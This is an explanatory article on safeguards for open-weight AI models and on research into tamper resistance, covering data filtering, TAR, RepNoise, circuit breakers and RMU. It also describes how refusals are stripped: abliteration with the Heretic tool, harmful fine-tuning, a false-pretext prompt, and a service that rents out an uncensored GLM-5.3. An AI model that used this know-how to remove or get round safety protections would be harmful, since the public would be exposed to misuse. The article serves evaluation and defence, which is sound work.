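# Safeguards AI Developers Used for Their Own Open-Weight Releases

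## What can a developer still control once a model's weights are public?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. The closed models behind ChatGPT and Claude stay on computers their owners control, and customers use them over the internet. With an open-weight model, a hospital can keep patient records on its own premises, and a small team can adapt the model to a language the big companies neglect. Anyone can also remove the protections the developer built in. Safeguards for open-weight models are the measures developers take, mostly before publication, to limit the harm people can do with a model afterwards.

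A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine how it turns an input into an output. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. A developer sets them by training the model. In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict text across trillions of words and word fragments and picks up most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks. Refusal training, which also comes after pretraining, teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place. The weights contain both the refusal behavior and the knowledge, including knowledge of chemistry, and anyone who has the weights can resume training where the developer stopped.

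### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI can't roll back gpt-oss-120b in this way, and that people were downloading that model more than three million times a month. Those copies would keep working even if OpenAI deleted its own.

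The developer also loses the ability to monitor use. The operator of a closed model can read incoming requests, check who its customers are and close the accounts of those who misuse it. An open-weight model runs on the user's own machine, offline if the user prefers, so the developer can't see how it is used. Some developers and researchers try to embed identifying marks in a model to trace altered copies back to the original. Such a mark might help an investigator later if it survives the alterations, but it doesn't prevent misuse.

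Patching gives a developer only a little control over a released model. The developer can publish a corrected version, but it reaches only the people who choose to install it, and anyone who wants the flaw has good reason to keep the old file.

### Safeguards by the stage at which they act

A developer has to apply most safeguards before anyone downloads the weights. The table sorts the main safeguards by stage. A "determined user" here is someone with ordinary technical means who sets out to defeat the safeguard.

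| Safeguard | When it acts | Does it survive a download? | Does it survive a determined user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining-data filtering | Before the model is first trained | Yes | Partly: the user has to supply the missing knowledge |
| Refusal training | After pretraining | Yes | No |
| Companion classifier | While the model runs | Only if whoever runs the model keeps it | No |
| Licence terms | From the download onwards | On paper | No |
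| Hosted access | Before publication, or instead of it | No | Partly, while the weights stay private |
| Decision not to release | Before publication | There is no download | Yes, unless someone steals the weights |

Pretraining-data filtering means removing text on dangerous subjects before the model is first trained. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, rates it among the most durable defences, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned. However, users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Casper and O'Brien's paper describes an experiment in which a model with no knowledge of biological threats still answered questions about them once testers gave it a textbook or a scientific paper. Filtering is also difficult where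 dangerous and useful knowledge are nearly the same, as in hacking and computer security.

Refusal training changes the weights themselves, so an ordinary user who downloads the model gets the refusals too. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo this training. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken it, so a company adapting a model for customer service may weaken the refusals without noticing. Researchers have proposed training methods meant to make refusals harder to remove, which may or may not work.

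A companion classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs. Casper and colleagues leave such filters out of their list of safeguards for open-weight models because anyone running the model can switch them off. That seems right for misuse, since a filter can't protect the public from whoever runs the model, but an honest company can still use one to protect its customers from the model. Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (October 2026), advises companies to keep filters and other controls outside the model because they can update those faster than anyone can retrain and redistribute weights.

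Licence terms have a similar limit. Google's use policy for Gemma forbids attempts to get around safety filters. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) studied refusal removal across ten base models. Its author made refusal-stripped copies of Gemma-2-27B for testing but withheld them, unsure whether the licence allowed their release. Other people had already posted refusal-stripped copies of the same model on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and such copies were public for nine of the ten models in the study. A licence may still restrain an identifiable company with a legal department, but this one did not keep refusal-stripped copies of Gemma from the public.

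With hosted access, people use the model on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter content, monitor use and ban users. A developer can offer this access before publishing the weights. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find software vulnerabilities, it first gave access to selected security partners in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (14 August 2026). It then widened access and later released the full weights. By 29 September, researchers at Anthropic had published tests of a copy they had modified to remove its refusals. The staged release therefore gave defenders a head start, probably of weeks, but Z.ai's hosted controls did not apply to downloaded copies.

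The remaining safeguard is the decision whether to release at all, which is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on the user's cooperation or ignorance. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer should base this decision on what a well-resourced group could make the model do through fine-tuning, since the model's behaviour at release is a poor guide to that. They also argue for stricter thresholds for open-weight models than for closed models of the same ability. Under their scheme, a developer suspends the release of a model that crosses a red line, such as a specified level of biological or cyber danger. If someone discovers the danger after publication, the weights remain public and only society's other defences are left.

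Developers use two measures of risk when deciding on a release. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, which is close to the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). A model that helps a criminal no more than a rival's model already on the internet has a marginal risk near zero, however capable it is. Absolute risk is the total risk a model poses, whatever else is available, so the same model may be too dangerous to publish even if several others like it are already out. Which measure should govern a release is disputed.

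### Removing refusals and adding skill

People may tamper with a model by changing its weights or internal activations, either to undo its safeguards or to add harmful skills.

A user who has the weights can remove the model's refusals or teach it dangerous skills it lacks. Removing refusals is enough when the model already has the ability the user wants. Teaching it a new skill takes suitable training data, computing power and some expertise. A safeguard can stop one of these and do nothing about the other. If a developer has filtered virology out of the pretraining data, a user who removes the refusals gets a model that answers every question but answers the virology ones badly. The filter doesn't stop a user who wants fraud scripts, because the model can already write those. Casper and colleagues find the same division in the research so far, where filtering out whole fields of science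 seems to build durable protection, but filtering meant to shape simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or the refusal of harmful requests, doesn't.

When a developer tests its model with the refusals removed, it learns how dangerous the model's existing knowledge is, but not how much more dangerous the model could become if someone added to that knowledge.

It is unclear how hard the second aim is. Computing power may not be much of a barrier for models of moderate size. Casper and O'Brien note that even when a model withstands thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Nobody has established whether obtaining the right training data is a serious obstacle. Modifying the largest models takes more work, and Tse and colleagues expect the risk there to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But they add that one capable team can modify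 a model and publish the result for everyone else to download.

### How cheap removing refusals has become

The most common way to remove a model's refusals is now abliteration, which means editing the model's weights to suppress them, with little or no training. The method grew out of a 2024 paper by Andrew Arditi and others, who found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. At first, using the method required an understanding of those internals, but in November 2025 a free tool named Heretic automated it.

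In May 2026, Financial Times reporters used Heretic to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, and the altered model answered questions that the original had declined, according to the newspaper's report in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Heretic's creator, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, told the Financial Times that people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times, and that he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google replied that abliteration is a known problem for all open models. Meta declined to comment.

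Weidmann reported his totals himself, and the first is hard to reconcile with an outside count. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original refusal-stripped models on Hugging Face, made by any method between January 2024 and early March 2026. About 89 new ones appeared each month before Heretic and about 338 a month after it, with Heretic responsible for a little over half of the later output. That implies roughly 800 Heretic models by early March, compared with the 3,500 that Weidmann claimed in May. Production may have surged in the spring, or he may be counting repackaged copies. The outside count is also uncertain because an AI classifier sorted the entries and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. The 13 million downloads could also represent far fewer than 13 million people.

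Abliterated models have clearly become more common, though. WXXI News reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July the site held more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic".

How people use models whose refusals have been removed is harder to establish. Security researchers use them to imitate attackers, and police forces could use them to rehearse a response to terrorism. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that rely on such models and classified a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve legitimate or malicious purposes.

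Taking the models down has had little effect. Other users repackage each original 2.4 times on average, usually in compressed form for home computers, and post the copies under separate accounts and on other sites. One repackager's account disappeared from Hugging Face after publishing 936 such files, but copies still circulate. Hugging Face bans models designed for breaking into systems, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for that. In early October 2026, it removed an abliterated version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but another abliterated version from the same maker stayed up.

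A model's size used to offer some protection, and GLM-5.3 is the best available test of how much is left. Anthropic's researchers spent about 2,200 hours of processor time and $4,400 on abliterating it, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. Refusal rates on three standard sets of harmful requests fell to between 2% and 12%. Scores on science questions held steady, and scores on some of the cyber tests fell by only a few per cent. The work takes far more than ten minutes on a home computer, but $4,400 is trivial for a criminal group, and only one group has to pay it. Anthropic's closed models compete with Z.ai's, which is a reason to replicate the results. Anthropic doesn't put all the blame on open weights, however. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past the model's safeguards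 in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, and the 64% came from a false pretext in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

Running a model as large as GLM-5.3 takes expensive hardware that most people who might misuse it don't own. But in September 2026, a company called Abliteration.ai began renting out access, through an ordinary web browser, to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reported that the company did not yet have robust identity checks.

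## How is a model trained to resist tampering?

Refusal training shapes how a model behaves at release but is not designed to withstand further training. In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) assumed that people would eventually obtain the weights of powerful models through a release or a leak. They proposed "self-destructing models", which would be so difficult to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch, but would still perform the tasks their developer intended.

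Training can make a model harder to adapt to a harmful task by increasing the data or the computing time an attacker needs. To measure the effect on data, Henderson and colleagues fine-tune both the protected model and a model with random weights on a fixed number of training examples for the harmful task, then subtract the random model's score from the protected model's. If the difference is zero or less, pretraining has given the attacker no head start. Where examples are plentiful, even a random model may eventually learn the task, but a pretrained model saves the attacker computing time, and the aim is to reduce that saving to zero. Henderson and colleagues' experiments tested only the effect on data.

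Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) is a training method with two nested loops. In the inner loop, the developer plays the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps. In the outer loop, the developer adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would leave the model performing poorly on the harmful task, while also training the model on a task it should still be able to do. Researchers call this meta-learning because the outer loop optimises how the model will respond to later training.

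Henderson and colleagues tested MLAC on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to remain able to guess a person's profession but resist being fine-tuned to guess their gender. They replaced the pronouns with gender-neutral ones because otherwise even a random model learned gender from ten examples. After MLAC, an attacker who tried 50 fine-tuning configurations did about as well as one who started from random weights. Leaving out the inner loop removed the effect, and 16 simulated steps during training were enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps.

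This is a toy result from one narrow task in a tiny model, with no test of whether honest users could still fine-tune the model for new purposes. Like the later methods described here, the method also requires the developer to name the harmful task in advance and have data for it.

### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended the two loops to a modern chat model with a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). They assume an attacker who has the weights and can fine-tune them freely for about 500 steps, where each step updates the weights once after a batch of examples. They also assume that nobody will attack the model with a large fraction of the computing used for pretraining, since someone with that much computing could train an unprotected model instead.

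TAR can protect either a safeguard that keeps knowledge of a dangerous subject out of the model or one that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

1. The developer installs an ordinary safeguard. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues train the model so that dangerous text produces random patterns in its internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes text. This safeguard works at release but falls to fine-tuning.
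2. In the inner loop, the developer copies the model and attacks the copy with 64 steps of fine-tuning. The attacks vary in their data and settings.
3. The developer measures how safe the attacked copy still is, using examples held back from the attack.
4. In the outer loop, the developer changes the original weights so that the attacked copy would have scored better, and at the same time trains the model to keep its ordinary abilities. Then the developer throws the copy away and starts again.

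Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the outer update 750 times for dangerous knowledge and 100 times for refusals. In symbols, the developer looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

> λ_TR · E[ L_TR( attack(θ); D_TR ) ] + λ_retain · L_retain( θ; D_retain )

- θ stands for the weights the developer will release.
- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for the average over the attacks used in training.
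- D_TR is the held-back set of examples on which the developer judges the attacked copy.
- L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is a number that is low when the attacked copy is still safe.
- D_retain is a set of ordinary text and conversations.
- L_retain, the retain loss, is low when the unattacked model still handles that ordinary material well.
- λ_TR and λ_retain are weightings that set how much the developer cares about resistance and about ordinary ability.

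The retain loss has two parts. The first is the usual error in predicting the next token (a word or word fragment). The second is the squared distance between the model's internal activations on ordinary text and those it had just after step 1. This second part penalises changes in how the model processes harmless text, even if its predictions are still good.

Minimising the sum exactly would take an enormous amount of computation, because the attacked weights depend on θ through 64 successive updates and the effect of a small change in θ would have to be traced through every one. TAR instead uses a first-order approximation, which treats the attacked weights as the original weights plus a fixed change. It computes the best direction of improvement at the attacked weights and moves the original weights in that direction. The approximation ignores how changing the original weights would alter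 the attack's updates.

Tamirisa and colleagues save more computing by treating points along a single 64-step attack as separate, shorter attacks. Even so, they used eight high-end data-centre processors for an eight-billion-parameter model, and they list scaling to larger models as an unsolved problem.

### Why knowledge and refusals need different losses

An attacker who fine-tunes a model on dangerous text is trying to lower its cross-entropy, the standard measure of error in predicting the next token. MLAC defends against this by training the model to have high cross-entropy after the attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a chat model, cross-entropy rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack but then fell and stayed low, so an attacker could still succeed by continuing to fine-tune.

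For dangerous knowledge they therefore chose entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over all next tokens. L_TR is the negative of the entropy, so the developer lowers it by making the attacked copy more uncertain. Entropy reaches its maximum, about 11.76 for the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, when the model gives every token the same probability. Training on entropy eventually kept the simulated attacker's error high through all 64 steps of the attack. In a comparison on biosecurity questions, attackers recovered an average accuracy of 50.6% against an adapted version of MLAC and 35.2% against TAR. The MLAC version also damaged general ability more.

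Blind guessing is acceptable when the developer wants to remove knowledge, but a model trained to refuse must still produce a sensible reply and favour it over a harmful answer it may be able to write. For refusals, TAR therefore uses the loss from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way of training models on pairs of better and worse answers. Each pair holds a refusal and a harmful answer to the same request. The simulated attacker fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers, and L_TR is low if the attacked copy still favours the refusals.

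A made-up example shows what the objective rewards. Two models know almost nothing about a dangerous subject at release, and each has a harmful-task loss L_TR of −10. The developer then attacks a copy of each. The weightings, λ_TR = 4 and λ_retain = 1, are the ones Tamirisa and colleagues used for biosecurity, but all the other numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| L_TR before the attack | −10 | −10 |
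| L_TR after the attack | −2 | −9 |
| Retain loss | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Objective (lower is better) | 4 × (−2) + 2.0 = −6.0 | 4 × (−9) + 2.5 = −33.5 |

Someone who tested the models only as released would rate A and B equally safe and might choose A, which is slightly better at ordinary work. B scores much better on the objective because it still lacks the harmful knowledge when attacked. If B's retain loss were 40, its total would be +4 and A would score better, so the developer can't get a good score by making the model bad at ordinary work.

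The sum doesn't include the loss before the attack, so TAR needs the ordinary safeguard in step 1. When Tamirisa and colleagues skipped that step, the model answered 47.3% of biosecurity questions correctly before any attack and 35.5% afterwards, so it was more dangerous as released than after tampering. With the ordinary safeguard but no tamper-resistance training, the figures were 27.3% before and 61.6% after.

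### TAR's results on dangerous knowledge

The main experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model. Tamirisa and colleagues measured the model's dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover expert knowledge close to hazardous information but don't ask for that information directly. They measured general ability with MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects, leaving out the subjects related to each danger. Random guessing scores 25% on either test.

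The tests consisted of 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biosecurity safeguard and 24 on each of the others. Each attack lasted 500 steps and was repeated three times with different random settings. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, unprotected model | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, after attack | General ability, unprotected | General ability, with TAR |
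|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

TAR was the only one of the five knowledge-removal methods in the main comparison that kept the biosecurity average below 61% after attack.

In biosecurity, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model at 30% or below, close to guessing. The other eight brought it back to between 43% and 68%, and the best of them nearly restored the unprotected score. Tamirisa and colleagues describe the results across the three subjects as near random chance for nearly all attacks, which overstates the protection in biosecurity. An attacker can try several attacks and keep the best result, so the worst case matters more than the average. The strongest attacks included parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular technique that uses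 relatively little compute and trains a small set of added weights. The chemical and cyber safeguards held up better, with worst cases of 38% and 36%, though there was less knowledge to recover in those subjects.

How well TAR works also depends on which attacks the developer simulates during training. An earlier version of the biosecurity model was weak against attacks that mixed harmless and dangerous training data. Adding a short attack of this kind to the training cut attackers' average accuracy on such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%. This approach helps less when the developer learns of a new attack only after publishing the weights.

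General ability fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A developer can reduce this loss by lowering the weighting λ_TR. With λ_TR at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on MMLU, and attackers recovered 39.9% on average. Some of the loss came from the ordinary safeguard rather than the simulated attacks, since the safeguard alone lowered MMLU from 67.3% to 59.7%.

Honest users can still adapt a TAR model to some extent. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, its economics score rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its dangerous knowledge barely changed. However, when TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model also loses much of its general ability. The researchers regard this as the attacker's problem, but it could also affect an honest user whose training data includes material similar to what the developer blocked, as a biology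 lab's might.

These figures replace stronger claims in the preprint, where Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) reported resistance to "thousands of steps" of fine-tuning, based on 28 attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long. Outside researchers then found that resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attack data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a software bug that had made their tests reuse data orders from training. They fixed the bug, and the final version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

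### TAR's results on refusals

TAR did much less for refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues ran five fine-tuning attacks, each using a set of 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They measured how often hostile prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection, got a harmful answer. After tampering, the rate was 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model and 63.9% for the TAR version. Before tampering, the TAR version gave harmful answers more often than the ordinary model, to 31.4% of the prompts against 14.7%. Its score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

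A developer who adopted this version would therefore release a less capable model that is easier to trick with prompts, in return for modestly better resistance to fine-tuning. All five attacks tested used fine-tuning. Abliteration was not among them, and Tamirisa and colleagues leave tampering by means other than fine-tuning to future work.

### Methods that rewrite internal representations

TAR is based on the outcome of an attack and doesn't specify how the model's internals should change to prevent it. Several other methods focus on the internals, motivated by the finding that safety training mostly hides harmful abilities. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, describes research in which fine-tuning added only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities, and removing the wrapper brought the old behaviour back.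 If safety training works this way, a lasting safeguard has to change the underlying representations, which are the patterns of activation that a given kind of text produces.

RepNoise, short for representation noising, is the only one of these methods designed for attackers who have the weights. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) train a model with a three-part loss. The first part preserves performance on harmless text, and the second makes the model worse at predicting harmful answers. The third pushes the activations that harmful text produces towards random noise, layer by layer, so that later fine-tuning has little structure to rebuild from.

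The researchers applied RepNoise to Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on up to 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. A classifier scored the answers from 0 (harmless) to 1. Across six attack settings, the unprotected model scored between 0.47 and 0.74, and the RepNoise model scored at most 0.13. Additional refusal training, which a developer might try first, gave no protection. RepNoise lowered the model's MMLU score by about one point, far less than TAR did, and the model could still learn harmless tasks.

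Rosati and colleagues also froze parts of the network while training the defence to see where the protection came from. Freezing the ten earliest layers removed the protection entirely, with a harmfulness score of 0.73, while freezing the last dozen or so made almost no difference. They conclude that a defence has to extend to the early layers, because harmful representations left intact there let an attacker recover the harmful behaviour.

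RepNoise resists fine-tuning, but only under narrow conditions. It worked against kinds of harm that the researchers had left out of the defence, provided the examples came from the same dataset. Harmful questions from a different dataset could break it, and an attacker has no reason to use the defender's dataset. Higher learning rates and more data could also break it. In refusal tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, a RepNoise version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 74.5% of hostile prompts after fine-tuning, no better than the ordinary Llama 3 model.

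Circuit breakers address a different threat, prompts that lead a model to give harmful answers. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to stop the model in the middle of such an answer, whatever prompt led to it. Training makes the model's activations during harmful output unrelated (geometrically, at right angles) to the original model's, while a retain loss keeps activations on harmless text where they were. When the altered model starts a harmful answer, the process that would have completed it no longer works, and the output breaks down.

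Circuit breakers were very effective against hostile prompts. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they cut the average attack success rate over ten test conditions from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss in conversational quality. Some of these attacks manipulated the model's inputs or activations directly, but none changed its weights. Tamirisa and colleagues found, however, that the circuit-breaker model complied with 1.4% of hostile prompts before tampering, the lowest rate of the five models they compared, and with 84.8% after tampering by fine-tuning, the highest. This means that a developer can't infer tamper resistance from a model's resistance to prompts. The finding did not come from a rival group, since several developers of circuit breakers also worked on TAR.

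Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is a form of unlearning, which is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with the test questions later used to evaluate TAR. RMU uses one set of texts to forget and another to retain. On the texts to forget, it pushes the model's activations towards a fixed random direction and makes them very large, which garbles what the later layers receive. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) explains that RMU needs little compute because it alters only a few consecutive layers.

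That economy may also be a weakness, if Rosati and colleagues are right that protection depends on depth. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) credits RMU with lowering biology scores on WMDP while barely reducing MMLU scores, but that claim covers only the model as released. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU version of Llama 3, its average biosecurity accuracy rose from 31.2% to 64.9%, most of the way to the unprotected model's 70.5%.

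### What came after TAR

Later work has tried either to make tampering harder or to make knowledge removal more precise. SEAM, which Wang and others published in 2025, is an example of the first approach. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) contrasts SEAM with TAR, treating the two as representative safeguards. TAR steers the weights to a region where harmful fine-tuning makes little progress, while SEAM causes harmful fine-tuning to backfire, which is close to the original idea of a self-destructing model. The 2026 paper found that simple attacks can still defeat such defences.

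The feature-selective version of RMU belongs to the second effort. Ordinary RMU disturbs activations indiscriminately, which is a problem when dangerous and useful knowledge share the same internal features. The new method chooses which features to disturb, which could reduce the damage to a model's legitimate knowledge of biology. But this selectivity gives no assurance that the model won't relearn the dangerous material when it is fine-tuned.

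These claims are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks and different measures of success. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this with a common set of nine tampering attacks, which it ran on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. As a rough comparison, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data and reported resistance to as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, while TAR's final version claims resistance to 500.

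The main published results for TAR, RepNoise and circuit breakers are also limited to models of seven or eight billion parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is about fifteen times larger, and TAR's training would have to simulate thousands of attack steps on a model that size before release.

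## Did tamper resistance hold up under independent testing?

Outside researchers broke both TAR and RepNoise within months of their publication, mostly with small variations on attacks that the defences' developers had already tried. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025; first published in December 2024) re-tested the models that the two teams had released, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 protected with RepNoise and an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 protected with TAR's biosecurity safeguard. Qi and colleagues, who work at Princeton and Google, attacked mainly by fine-tuning, the one kind of tampering both teams had claimed their defences could withstand.

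### Repeating the original attacks

The smallest change Qi and colleagues made to the original RepNoise tests was to run each attack five times, shuffling the training examples. The original tests had used a single fixed order, and the order affects the result. Qi and colleagues kept the RepNoise team's own code and settings. At two of the three learning rates (which set how far each training step moves the weights), the worst of the five runs left the RepNoise model about as harmful as an ordinary Llama 2 that had undergone the same attack.

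Independent testers repeated three of the attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of them failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. In the new tests, each attack reached more than 60% in at least one of five runs, close to the unprotected model's score. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so the TAR team had probably reported its results correctly but done too few runs.

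Attacks on both defences also worked more reliably when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' custom training code with a widely used public library. After a modest change to the training settings, an attack on TAR that had sometimes failed succeeded consistently. Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works by making the first few steps of fine-tuning unstable, which leads to large updates that damage the attacker's copy of the model. If so, TAR offers little protection against anyone whose training stays stable.

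The first TAR model still held much of its biosecurity knowledge as released, before any tampering. It had scored close to random guessing on the biosecurity questions, but when Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in Llama 3's normal conversation format and graded its full written answers, its accuracy rose above 45%.

Independent testers then fine-tuned the RepNoise and TAR models on harmless data. If a safeguard has removed knowledge, training on unrelated text shouldn't bring it back. But 100 harmless examples were enough for the RepNoise model to recover much of its ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model largely recovered its biosecurity score after fine-tuning on text covering knowledge its developers had wanted it to keep. That text was also about biology, which makes the TAR result slightly weaker evidence, but both results suggest that the defences hid knowledge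 more than they erased it.

The original evaluations also had flaws. About three-quarters of the examples in RepNoise's test set also appeared in the data Rosati and colleagues used to train and attack the model. TAR's preprint averaged its results over 28 attacks, 20 of which used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used the parameter-efficient technique that broke the safeguard, so they had little effect on the average.

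Qi and colleagues advise developers to say exactly which modifications a defence is meant to withstand, and to test it with attacks designed specifically against it. They don't ask for perfect protection, but they want evaluators to repeat each attack with different random settings, report the worst result and check for side effects. They also want evaluators to be cautious about claiming that a model has "unlearned" anything before they have tried rewording the test and training the model on unrelated data.

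### The corrections to TAR

The TAR team corrected both its model and its claims. On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced in *tamper-resistance*, their public code repository, that they had found contamination in one of their datasets, the instruction-following conversations meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They trained a replacement model and asked other researchers to use it.

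Qi and colleagues used the replacement for most of their tests, including the repeated attacks. It fixed the weakness to conversation format, but it was oversensitive to harmless biology questions and answered some harmful requests that the ordinary Llama model would have refused.

On 10 February 2025, Tamirisa and colleagues corrected the claim in their paper's abstract from "thousands" of fine-tuning steps to "hundreds". The version published at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, kept the change.

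After these corrections, the two teams' figures are fairly close. The strongest attack in the final TAR paper brought biosecurity accuracy back to 68%, which is consistent with what Qi and colleagues found. Tamirisa and colleagues still emphasize the average over many attacks, while Qi and colleagues focus on any attack that succeeds.

In a separate test for the MIT thesis *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) found that TAR resisted tampering better than a model with no safeguard. However, the same attack succeeded from some random starting conditions and failed from others, and an attacker needs only one success.

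### What tampering tests find that prompt tests miss

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested a wider range of defences against a common set of attacks. They used eight methods to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology and saved eight versions from each. They also tested the TAR team's replacement model, for a total of 65 models. Five of the eleven attacks altered the prompt, and six altered the model's activations or weights. The group included Domenic Rosati, the first author of the RepNoise paper.

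The table shows results for four of the eight methods, using the version of each that best combined unlearning with general ability. The middle columns give percentage accuracy on biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%. The last column gives the MT-Bench conversation score out of ten, before any attack.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Conversation score |
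|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 70 | 75 | 71 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 6.8 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 | 7.1 |
| Circuit breakers | 26 | 28 | 66 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 1.2 |

As in the TAR team's tests, the circuit-breaker model withstood prompts far better than tampering. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 steps or 128 examples, and a single step raised accuracy by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods.

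TAR was the exception, with only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raising its accuracy by more than ten points. But the TAR models often struggled to write fluently, so Che and colleagues call their robustness "unremarkable." The TAR model in the table still scored 54% on MMLU, so a developer who measured general ability only with multiple-choice questions could miss how much worse its writing had become.

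Tampering tests can also help estimate how a model will respond to prompts nobody has tried yet. A prompt test shows only the worst behaviour the testers found. In 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then contributed prompt attacks that it kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning did at least as well as these in 60 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning therefore usually gave a cautious estimate of what prompts could achieve, which is useful for closed models too.

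Che and colleagues found similar weaknesses in nine publicly available versions of Llama 3, including eight that their makers had trained to refuse harmful requests. They tested only variants of one eight-billion-parameter model and warn that other models may behave differently.

### Comparing defences on equal terms

*TamperBench*, the common set of attacks from 2026, tries 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of model and attack. It keeps the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, an attack could count as a success even if the resulting model agreed to everything but could do very little.

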